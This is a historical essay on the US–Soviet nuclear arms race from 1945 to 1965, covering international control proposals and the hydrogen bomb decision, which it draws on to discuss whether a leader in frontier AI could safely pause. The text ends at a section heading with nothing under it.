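# The Nuclear Arms Race of 1945–1965 and the Question of Pausing a Technological Lead

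## The build-up from 1945 to the mid-1960s, and what would count as a pause

The nuclear arms race was the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to build nuclear weapons and the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carry them. It began in 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb and dropped two on Japan, and it lasted until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Nearly all of the growth in the American arsenal came in the first two decades, when it went from 2 bombs in the official count for 1945 to more than 31,000 warheads in 1965. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and had about 6,000 warheads by 1965. The two governments agreed on almost no limits in that time. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that all countries together have built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, of which the United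 States made 53 percent and the Soviet Union and Russia 44 percent.

At several points scientists, officials or heads of government considered stopping or slowing the nuclear build-up, most famously before the United States decided to build the hydrogen bomb. Those moments are now also relevant to whether the leader in artificial intelligence could safely slow down. Both the historical argument and the one about AI depend on what nuclear weapons could do and how far ahead the leading country really was.

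### The weapons and why each step mattered

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each split nucleus releases neutrons that split more nuclei, and this chain reaction ends in about a millionth of a second. A bomb's yield is the energy of its explosion, measured in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons* (2000) lists 21 kilotons for the test bomb that the United States exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, 15 for the Hiroshima bomb and 21 for the Nagasaki bomb.

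In a hydrogen bomb, radiation from a fission bomb squeezes and heats a separate charge of fusion fuel until hydrogen nuclei fuse, which releases much more energy. Fission bombs are limited to some hundreds of kilotons, because too much uranium or plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction prematurely. Fusion fuel has no such limit, so yields rose to megatons, or millions of tons of TNT. The largest American test, in 1954, yielded 15 megatons, and the largest Soviet test, in 1961, yielded 50. Vaynman and Williams (2005), in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, call hydrogen bombs roughly a thousand times as powerful as fission bombs. That ratio fits a comparison of the 1954 test with the Hiroshima bomb, but it is too high for most of the weapons the two sides deployed. According to Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, the first Minuteman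 missiles carried 1 megaton, or about 67 times the Hiroshima yield. Higher yields also made long-range missiles more useful, because early missiles could miss their targets by miles and only a very large explosion could make up for the error.

At first, bombers carried almost all strategic nuclear weapons, which are, broadly, those meant for the enemy's homeland. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, counts about 7,000 such American weapons in 1960, only 47 of them on missiles. A bomber took hours to reach its target, so the enemy could detect it on radar and its own commanders could call it back. Bombers were most vulnerable on the ground. By Norris and Cochran's account, the United States kept about 30 percent of its bombers ready to be airborne within about fifteen minutes for most of the Cold War, so that a surprise attack would not catch them all at their bases. The Soviet Union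 did not keep its bombers on alert because it believed it would have time to launch or disperse them.

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could travel between the superpowers' homelands in about half an hour. Neither side had a reliable defence against it in these years, and nobody could recall one after launch. Leaders might once have had hours to judge a warning, but now they had minutes. Many of the early missiles were also easy to destroy. According to Norris and Cochran, 128 of the 197 Soviet SS-7 missiles (NATO's name for them) deployed at the 1965 peak were at "soft" sites, which had no protection against a nearby explosion. A government that expects to lose its missiles in an attack has a reason to fire them early, on a warning that may be false.

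Missile submarines eased that problem because an enemy could not easily find them. They were the best example of a second-strike force, one that can survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If both sides have such a force, neither gains much by striking first. How well it worked depended on how many boats were at sea. Norris and Cochran put that share, over the Cold War as a whole, at 60 to 65 percent for the American navy and 15 to 20 percent for the Soviet navy, though some Soviet boats could also fire from the dockside.

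In *The End of Overkill?*, a Cato Institute paper, Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) doubt that survivability explains why the United States ended up with bombers, land missiles and submarines. In their account, the mix grew out of competition between the military services to meet the Soviet threat, and the arguments for it came afterwards. If so, part of the build-up was driven from within Washington and might have continued even if the Soviets had paused. The more familiar explanation is the security dilemma, in which what one side does to be safer makes the other less safe, so both arm. The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on what would have had to change for the build-up to stop.

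### How many weapons, and who had them first

A country's stockpile is the number of warheads it holds, whether or not they are mounted on missiles or aircraft, excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The American figures below are official. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives those for the years to 1960, and the U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014) gives those for 1965 and 1967. The yields also come from the Department of Energy. The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who for years compiled the Nuclear Notebook, a standard public count of the world's arsenals. CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, reprints their series in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

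| Year | US warheads | Total US yield (megatons) | Soviet warheads | US warheads for each Soviet one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 | – |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 5 | 60 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 | 12 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,605 | 12 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 15,153 | 6,129 | 5 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 | 8,339 | 4 |

The Soviet figures are much less certain than the American ones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) warns that exact numbers are secret and that estimates rely on public information, historical records and occasional leaks. Even the American figures depend on who counts and at what point in the year. Norris and Kristensen give 369 American warheads for 1950, while the official count is 299. These uncertainties don't change the general picture that the American arsenal was many times larger than the Soviet one throughout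 the period.

Hydrogen bombs arrived in quantity between 1954 and 1955, when the total yield of American warheads rose more than eightfold, from 339 megatons to 2,880 (see the yield column), while their number rose by about two fifths. The number of warheads grew fastest a few years later, and in 1960 American factories built 7,178, or nearly twenty a day. The American total then rose every year until it peaked in 1967. The Soviet total passed it in 1978 and rose every year until 1986.

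Between 1955 and 1967 the Soviet Union fell more years behind the United States, even as the ratio between their stockpiles steadily narrowed. The Soviet stockpile of 1955 was about the size that the American one had reached five or six years earlier, in 1949 or 1950. The Soviet stockpile of 1965 matched the American one of 1957 or 1958, a lag of seven to eight years, and by 1967 the lag was between eight and nine. The Soviet Union closed the gap in numbers only after the United States had stopped adding to its own stockpile.

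A competitor can lead in numbers of weapons or in time, by reaching the same capability earlier than the next. The lead in time matters more to the question of pausing. The next table gives the dates of the main firsts. The bomb dates are first tests, and the missile and submarine dates are entry into service. For Soviet missiles and submarines, the table uses the first year in which Norris and Cochran count any.

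| Capability | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 3 years |
| ICBM on duty | 31 October 1959 | 1960 | 2 to 14 months |
| Submarine with ballistic missiles | 15 November 1960 | 1958 | None; the Soviet Union was about 2 years ahead |

Only the fission dates are undisputed. The hydrogen bomb dates depend largely on the definition. Vaynman and Williams say both countries had one by 1953, which makes sense if one counts a Soviet test of August 1953 that used some fusion fuel but got most of its energy from fission. By that definition, the American lead was nine months. The 1955 date marks the first Soviet bomb of the two-stage type described above. It is the better comparison with the American test of 1952, although the American device was a laboratory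 installation too large for any aircraft to drop.

The ICBM row has a similar problem. The Soviet Union flew an ICBM first, in August 1957, about fifteen months before an American one flew its full range. The United States was ahead only in putting missiles on duty, and Norris and Cochran caution that American government sources disagree about when Soviet missiles became operational. The bias runs the other way for submarines. The first Soviet boats were diesel-powered, carried three missiles each and had to surface to fire them, whereas the American *George Washington* was nuclear-powered and carried sixteen missiles that it could fire underwater. Soviet submarines with sixteen missiles first appear in Norris and Cochran's tables at the end of 1968, which would make the American lead in that kind of submarine seven to eight years.

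A first test is also a poor measure of a usable force. Three years into its monopoly, the United States had 50 bombs, and at the start of December 1948 it had about 60 bombers that could carry them, the total of the three types that Norris and Cochran list. Their count of Soviet long-range bombers begins only in 1956, with 40 aircraft, seven years after the first Soviet bomb. The "American lead" therefore ranged from a Soviet lead to an American one of about a decade, depending on the capability and on what counts as having it.

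### What would count as a pause

Restraint is any deliberate limit on what a state or company could otherwise build, test or deploy. "Deliberate" rules out a good deal. Between 1960 and 1961 the total yield of the American stockpile fell by almost half, which looks like disarmament until one sees that the number of warheads rose by some 3,600 in the same year. The air force was getting lighter bombs of lower yield, and the largest ones were on their way out. Restraint in the proper sense came in five kinds:

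- A halt, in which a state stops building, testing or deploying something. A pause is a temporary halt to a defined activity, by one side or by several. If it rests on each side's word and not on a treaty, it is a moratorium.
- A cap on numbers, which sets a ceiling. Both sides may still replace old weapons with better ones underneath it.
- A ban on one activity, such as testing in the atmosphere, while the rest of the programme goes on.
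- Safety devices and procedures, such as locks on warheads or a rule that no one person can launch a missile. These make an accident or an unauthorised launch less likely.
- Channels of communication, such as a direct line between capitals, which make it less likely that a misunderstanding ends in war.

Grouping these measures together as "restraint" can overstate what happened, because a state can fit better locks to its warheads while building twice as many of them. Halts, caps and bans limit what a state can do, and they usually require either some trust in the other side or verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement. A government can improve its own locks without another state's agreement.

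To compare the cases, it helps to ask of each what the risk shock was, what stopped, what continued and how long the restraint lasted. A risk shock is an event that makes a possible catastrophe vivid to leaders or the public, such as an accident, a crisis or a rival's first test. It need not push towards caution, since a rival's test can just as well frighten a government into building faster. People most often leave out the question of what continued. Stockpile figures provide a rough check on this. Neither side's total fell in any year between 1949 and 1967, so no restraint of that period was strong enough to shrink an arsenal, whatever else it achieved.

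The length of a pause matters mostly in relation to the lead. If a country with a lead of *L* years stops for *P* years while its rival continues at the same speed, its remaining lead is *L* − *P*. A three-year halt in the American fission programme just before the first test would have left a lead of about thirteen months. The same halt just before the first American ICBM went on duty would have put the United States well behind. The assumption about the rival's speed is the weak point in this arithmetic. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its bomb so quickly without stealing secrets from the American project. If that is right, pausing the American project would also have slowed the Soviet one, at least for fission bombs, and the lead would have shrunk by less than *P* years.

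People who argue about AI ask these questions because the choice looks broadly similar. Some want the developers of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, to slow down until the risks are better understood. A common reply is that a rival would use the time to catch up, which assumes that the rival is close behind and racing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay challenges that reply with two nuclear cases, the fear of a German bomb and the fear of a Soviet lead in missiles. In both, American experts raced against a competitor who turned out to be far behind. But the essay also supports the reply by noting that software may be harder to verify than traditional military hardware, and the AI expert Missy Cummings has warned that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake. A government may therefore find it even harder to know how large its lead is or whether a rival has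 really stopped. Some people also hope that a harmful but survivable incident, a "warning shot", would bring restraint where argument had failed, and the nuclear accidents and crises provide some test of that hope.

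## The attempt at international control during the American monopoly, 1945–1949

Until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. During those years it offered to hand the dangerous parts of the technology to an international authority and, at the end of the process, to give up its bombs. The Soviet Union made a counter-offer, but neither government accepted the other's terms, and both kept working on weapons during the negotiations.

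The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned international control into official policy, but some scientists had proposed it earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, advised the American government that other countries could catch up within four years. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb. In December Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and Washington had to decide what to propose there.

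### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan was meant to work

The American proposal grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Lilienthal chaired the five consultants who wrote it, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, did most of the drafting.

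*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected the idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to guess what the operators of a lawful plant meant to do with its output. One large uranium-enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. The work would be too dreary to attract good scientists, and weaker ones would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

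The consultants' answer was to make the dangerous activities illegal for everyone except an international body, the Atomic Development Authority. The plan worked as follows:

1. Control would start with uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of either metal occur in relatively few places.
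2. The Authority would survey the world for both metals, own or lease every useful deposit, and do all the mining and refining.
3. It would also own and run every plant that could produce bomb material in quantity, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives.
4. Governments, universities and companies could do the safer work under licence, such as making medical isotopes or running power stations on specially treated fuel.
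5. The Authority would spread its plants and stocks among several countries, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

Under the rules proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, any government that opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever it planned to do with the ore. The report called such a mine a "red light". Other countries could act on it at once, without waiting for evidence of a bomb.

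All this would have provided warning but little physical protection. The consultants expected the Authority's plants to have at most a token guard, which could not hold off the host country's army. If one government seized a plant, its rivals would have to respond by seizing the plants on their own territory. Bernard Baruch, the financier who later presented the American plan, estimated in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that a country could build a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Once the system was fully operating, several powers would therefore have been about a year from a bomb, and the American lead would have disappeared.

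The treated fuel was the weakest part of the design. "Denaturing" meant adding an isotope that would make the fuel useless as an explosive and would be hard to remove chemically. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process with a large industrial effort. Less than two weeks after publication, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had convened a group of scientists to examine how much safety denaturing offered, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the hope placed in denaturing was misguided and that the planners could plausibly have known this at the time.

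The report also described the finished system much more clearly than the steps for reaching it. The Authority had to gain control of raw materials first, but the consultants left the order of most later steps to negotiation. In its covering letter, Acheson's committee stressed that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The consultants reassured American readers that if the effort collapsed halfway, the United States would still be in a favourable position because it would have plants on its territory throughout, a reassurance that gave the Soviet Union reason for suspicion.

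### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Baruch to lead the negotiations largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. By Zaidi and Dafoe's account, Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and the plan he presented on 14 June 1946 differed from it in several ways. He gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining. More importantly, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no great power be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

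Baruch also settled the timing, which the consultants had left open. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes this as an offer to eliminate the entire American stockpile once no other state could build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe see a "hidden U.S. veto" in Baruch's order of steps, because the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to a survey of raw materials while the United States gave up little. That criticism partly applies to the earlier report, which had also put raw materials first.

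The most public quarrel was over the veto, although it probably mattered less than the order of steps. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it with or without a Security Council vote. Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which made it hard for him to give way. The veto looked more useful from Moscow, because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. A Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, expected any controlling body to be American in practice.

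Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that banned the production and use of atomic weapons. In a report home that evening, the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) said that signatories would have to destroy all their bombs within three months. Meanwhile, a committee would consider methods of policing, control and sanctions. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain in place.

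### Who gives up what first

Both governments said they wanted a world without national atomic arsenals, but each wanted the other to take the first serious risk.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium, including in the Soviet Union | All states stop making bombs and destroy those they have |
| Later step | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | A committee works out inspection and sanctions |
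| Position if the process stops halfway | The Soviet Union has revealed its resources, and the United States still has its bombs | The United States has no bombs, and the Soviet Union may have a secret programme |

Wallace compared the American plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while one side could use its monopoly to coerce the other.

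The United States could also have replaced its bombs more easily than the Soviet Union could have restored its secrecy. The United States had about 7 bombs at the end of 1946 and 13 a year later. At that rate, it could have replaced 7 destroyed bombs in a little over a year if it had kept its plants and staff. The Soviet Union could not have made its mines and factories secret again once foreigners had seen them. But some American disclosures would also have been permanent. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable country as much as one year out of five.

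American officials took the temporary loss of a few bombs seriously. OSTI's *international control*, a Department of Energy history, explains that the army was demobilising rapidly and that officials saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe. The United States would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls, and it never considered concessions on the basic plan.

Negotiators can sometimes ease this kind of problem by dividing an exchange into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. The Commission's mandate called for such stages, each building confidence for the next. But the Soviet Union had no bombs, so the two sides could not reduce their stocks one for one. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that two equally armed powers would have found a fair bargain more easily. They also note that, whatever the order of steps, inspections thorough enough to convince the United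 States that there was no secret Soviet programme would have shown the Americans where to strike.

At the end of December 1946 the Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, the plan went no further. Gromyko presented a more detailed Soviet control plan the following June, but Time judged that little in it was new.

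### What both states built during the talks

On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded a second there, under water, on 25 July. The two bombs were a substantial share of the American stock at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe connect the tests with rivalry between the armed services, each of which wanted a larger part in atomic policy. The tests may not have been meant as a signal to Moscow, but they fitted the Soviet case against Baruch. In the same week, according to the press report *SOVIET’S PROPOSAL* in Papers Past, Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that nobody could reconcile making atomic weapons with using atomic energy only for peaceful purposes.

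Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima. In 1946 his engineers were still struggling with their first experimental reactor and with separating uranium on a large scale. They had some help from the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet secret police had translated it and printed 30,000 copies. Groves had supported its publication because he mistakenly believed it would be of little use to the Soviets.

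So nothing stopped on either side during the negotiations, even for a few months.

### Whether Stalin would have accepted any plan

Most of the evidence suggests that Stalin would not have agreed to international control. He had started his crash programme ten months before there was an American plan to accept or reject. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the early Cold War historians David Holloway, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, conclude that he was unlikely to agree to any form of control. He did not seem to fear an arms race, he opposed foreign inspections, and he saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

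Stalin's cables from late 1946, which Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, complicate the picture slightly. In October Skobeltsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to add permanent international control with special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved within two days. But Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He thinks they wanted to offer a reasonable-sounding alternative and deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. The details support him, since the new bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

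Still, no American plan offered substantial disarmament at the start, so Stalin's response to such an offer was never tested. Gromyko also recalled Stalin's understanding that Truman would not give up atomic weapons, so the Soviets may have refused partly because they expected the Americans to keep theirs. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Stalin would very probably have refused foreign control of Soviet mines and plants, which the American plan required. One can only guess whether early American disarmament would have persuaded him to slow his own programme, but the crash programme makes it seem unlikely.

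### Whether Washington showed restraint

While it had a monopoly on atomic weapons, the United States offered to give them up, built few at first, and did not attack the Soviet Union. Each of these choices can look like restraint.

The offer placed no limit on what the United States could build until the final stages of a process that never began. The small stockpile is even weaker evidence of restraint, because there is no sign that anyone chose its size. In January 1946 military planners selected 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would have 196 bombs, including reserves, when the country had only a handful. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs there were. None of the bases in the plan had the pits needed to load atomic bombs onto aircraft.

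The rejection of preventive war is a better case, though it concerned using weapons and did not limit building them. Zaidi and Dafoe list a range of people who favoured force or the threat of it, including the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. The military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to bomb Soviet atomic facilities if Moscow refused an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had pacifist sympathies, wanted the United States to threaten war.

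The United States held back from attacking partly by choice. The public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack was contrary to American principles. The United States also had too few bombs and too small an army to be sure of winning, and its planners did not know where the main Soviet facilities were. The Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year, and millions of people would have died. Many officials also believed that they had plenty of time, so American restraint depended partly on a mistake about how long the lead would last. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike might have become a realistic option if Washington had been more alarmed about Soviet progress and had known where to aim.

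### Secrecy and half-hearted support

That mistake is central to the conclusions of Zaidi and Dafoe's study, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI to see what the episode could teach about controlling other powerful technologies. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, which he could not mention in public. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard expected a much shorter monopoly, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly, and Groves could reply to those who disagreed that they lacked his information.

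The error affected the negotiations as well as the talk of war. Officials who expected the monopoly to last twenty years rather than four saw far more to lose by sharing it and less to fear if the talks failed. Many ordinary Americans were less optimistic than Groves. In polls from September 1945, about 70 percent opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, yet 90 percent thought other countries would soon have it anyway.

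Zaidi and Dafoe also find that radical schemes can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have given a United Nations body ownership of mines and factories inside sovereign states, which no government had seriously proposed for any other weapon. The recent war, the founding of the United Nations and the prestige of the atomic scientists helped the plan gain support.

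Much of that support was shallow. Some officials backed negotiations because they were popular, or because they expected Moscow to be blamed if the talks failed. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy away from Congress. Groves signed the committee's letter recommending the plan, but two months earlier he had told Congress that without an enforceable world agreement America must have "exclusive supremacy" in atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 both Washington and Moscow were negotiating only for propaganda.

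They doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have saved the plan. Success, in their view, would have required a very different world, perhaps one with less conflict over Europe and Asia, or one in which Stalin had died in 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating. They acknowledge that a single case cannot show how often such schemes fail. It does give reason to be cautious about official endorsements. The American government could adopt a plan to abolish its own arsenal because giving up the weapons was the last step, and it never had to decide whether to take that step.

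## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

The American monopoly on atomic bombs ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first. Moscow did not announce the test, but the United States detected its fallout (Milestone Documents, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*), and President Truman made the news public on 23 September. Four months later he announced that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb. Of all the decisions of the period, this one comes closest to a country with a technological lead choosing whether to hold back. The United States was far ahead in fission bombs, nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, and the government's senior scientific advisers had recommended against trying.

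The Soviet test should not have come as a surprise. In 1945 most American atomic scientists expected a Soviet bomb within four or five years, according to the physicist Herbert York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, and it took four years and six weeks. But many officials and members of Congress had forgotten that estimate or never heard it, and they thought the Soviet Union was technologically backward. They had also counted on the American monopoly to offset the larger communist armies. The news came after a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and a Soviet blockade of Berlin, and as the communists were winning the civil war in China.

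This sudden rise in risk made officials in Washington want to build faster. The director of the Los Alamos laboratory proposed a six-day working week. Most other proposals were for more uranium and more kinds of fission bomb. The most radical was a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then usually called the "Super". Theorists had worked on it for seven years at low priority and without practical result.

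### The advisers' case for holding back

Lewis Strauss was one of five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built American nuclear weapons. On 5 October he urged his colleagues to make a "quantum jump", with an effort as large as the wartime bomb project if necessary. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. Oppenheimer chaired this group of nine scientists and engineers, and eight of them met on 29 and 30 October.

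None of the eight General Advisory Committee members who took part would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought it could probably be made, and gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They objected because the bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs, and they thought using it would mean killing vast numbers of civilians. They also expected its existence to turn world opinion against the United States.

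Members of the General Advisory Committee disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote in a majority annex that "a super bomb should never be produced". They wanted the United States to commit unconditionally not to build it, and they hoped the example would help to limit future wars. They argued that American work on the weapon would not deter the Soviet Union from developing it, and that if the Soviets ever used it, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of fission bombs.

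The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi signed a separate annex that condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that Truman also invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. If a country did break it, the United States would still have its fission bombs.

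The claim that fission bombs were an adequate answer depends partly on how blast damage grows with yield. The radius of destruction increases roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area increases with the two-thirds power:

area destroyed ∝ yield^(2/3)

A bomb with 100 times the yield destroys about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the yield about 100 times the area. The majority annex gives almost the same range, 20 to 100. Few cities were large enough for the biggest superbombs, so much of the destruction would fall outside the target, while planners could spread fission bombs that destroyed the same total area among many targets. In 1950 the United States had hundreds of fission bombs, and the Soviet Union had only a handful.

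In the same report, the committee asked the commission to study new plants for producing bomb material and called for more work on tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. It also strongly supported "boosted" bombs, in which a small amount of fusion fuel makes a fission explosion more efficient. These recommendations were far from general disarmament. If Truman had taken all of the committee's advice, the United States would have banned work on the hydrogen bomb while speeding up its fission programme.

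In 1954 Oppenheimer tried to describe the committee's opposition as limited to the circumstances of 1949. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces the exchange in which a lawyer read the words "never be produced" back to him and asked whether the committee had opposed only a crash programme. He conceded that it had opposed the programme itself.

The commissioners split three to two against developing the superbomb. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum to Truman, gave the views of both sides. Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, thought that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their security problems and that the superbomb would make this worse. Henry Smyth, also in the majority, argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a programme already going at full speed. He wanted new talks on international control,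 and an early review of the decision if they failed.

### The case for building it

Strauss answered the reversibility argument in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). He warned that if the United States renounced the bomb and then changed its mind during a tense period, other countries might see the reversal as a sign of hostile intent. He also doubted that Soviet leaders would believe an American renunciation, or that a "government of atheists" would give up the weapon on moral grounds. He argued that the United States should never renounce on its own a weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to acquire. He estimated that development might take only about two years and that the Soviets might have started several years earlier.

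The commission's November memorandum had warned that about ten superbombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss reported that later studies put the number at many hundreds.

The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez campaigned for the hydrogen bomb within the government. According to York, its supporters thought that American restraint would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They saw no moral difference between the hydrogen bomb and any other weapon. Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote Truman a long letter urging an all-out effort and calling the decision one of the gravest that any American president had faced.

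The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, were more measured and probably more influential. In *The United States Military Position* (1949), they wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that an American decision not to build it would not stop others. They expected a small number of hydrogen bombs to replace a larger number of fission bombs and, at high yields, to make better use of scarce uranium. The commission had told Truman nearly the opposite, that superbombs might add little to the area the United States could destroy by 1956. Both claims were guesses, because nobody had a working design.

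Both camps assumed that the Soviet Union could probably build a hydrogen bomb. They disagreed mainly about whether it would be dangerous when the United States had hundreds of fission bombs. The Joint Chiefs did not explain in their memorandum why those fission bombs would fail to deter a Soviet attack. The General Advisory Committee gave only a slightly longer answer, which did not address how allies, voters or Soviet leaders might react to an apparent Soviet lead.

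### Truman's decision and NSC-68

Truman asked three officials to advise him: Acheson, who was now secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, and Lilienthal. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the process in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The three officials met only twice, because Louis Johnson and Lilienthal could not get on. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. Bundy, who admired both scientists, adds that neither ever gave solid reasons for hoping it would.

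By 19 January 1950 Truman had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense". Newspapers had begun to report the secret debate, and he wanted to decide before the public joined in. The committee brought him its recommendation on 31 January, in a seven-minute meeting. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when everyone nodded, said, "we have no choice".

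Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) was low-key. In it, he said he had directed the commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman (1950) ordered the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible and asked it to say nothing more in public. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

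Acheson had made one concession to Lilienthal by recommending a general review of military and diplomatic policy. Lilienthal had hoped to use such a review to block immediate action on the bomb. Instead, the review produced NSC-68, which Paul Nitze's staff at the State Department completed in April 1950. NSC-68 called for a rapid build-up of American military strength, and Truman and Congress funded the build-up after the Korean War began in June.

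The physicists still had no workable design for a hydrogen bomb. That August, Los Alamos could not say in its *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or economical. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam solved the problem in early 1951 by devising the two-stage design.

### A test ban without inspectors

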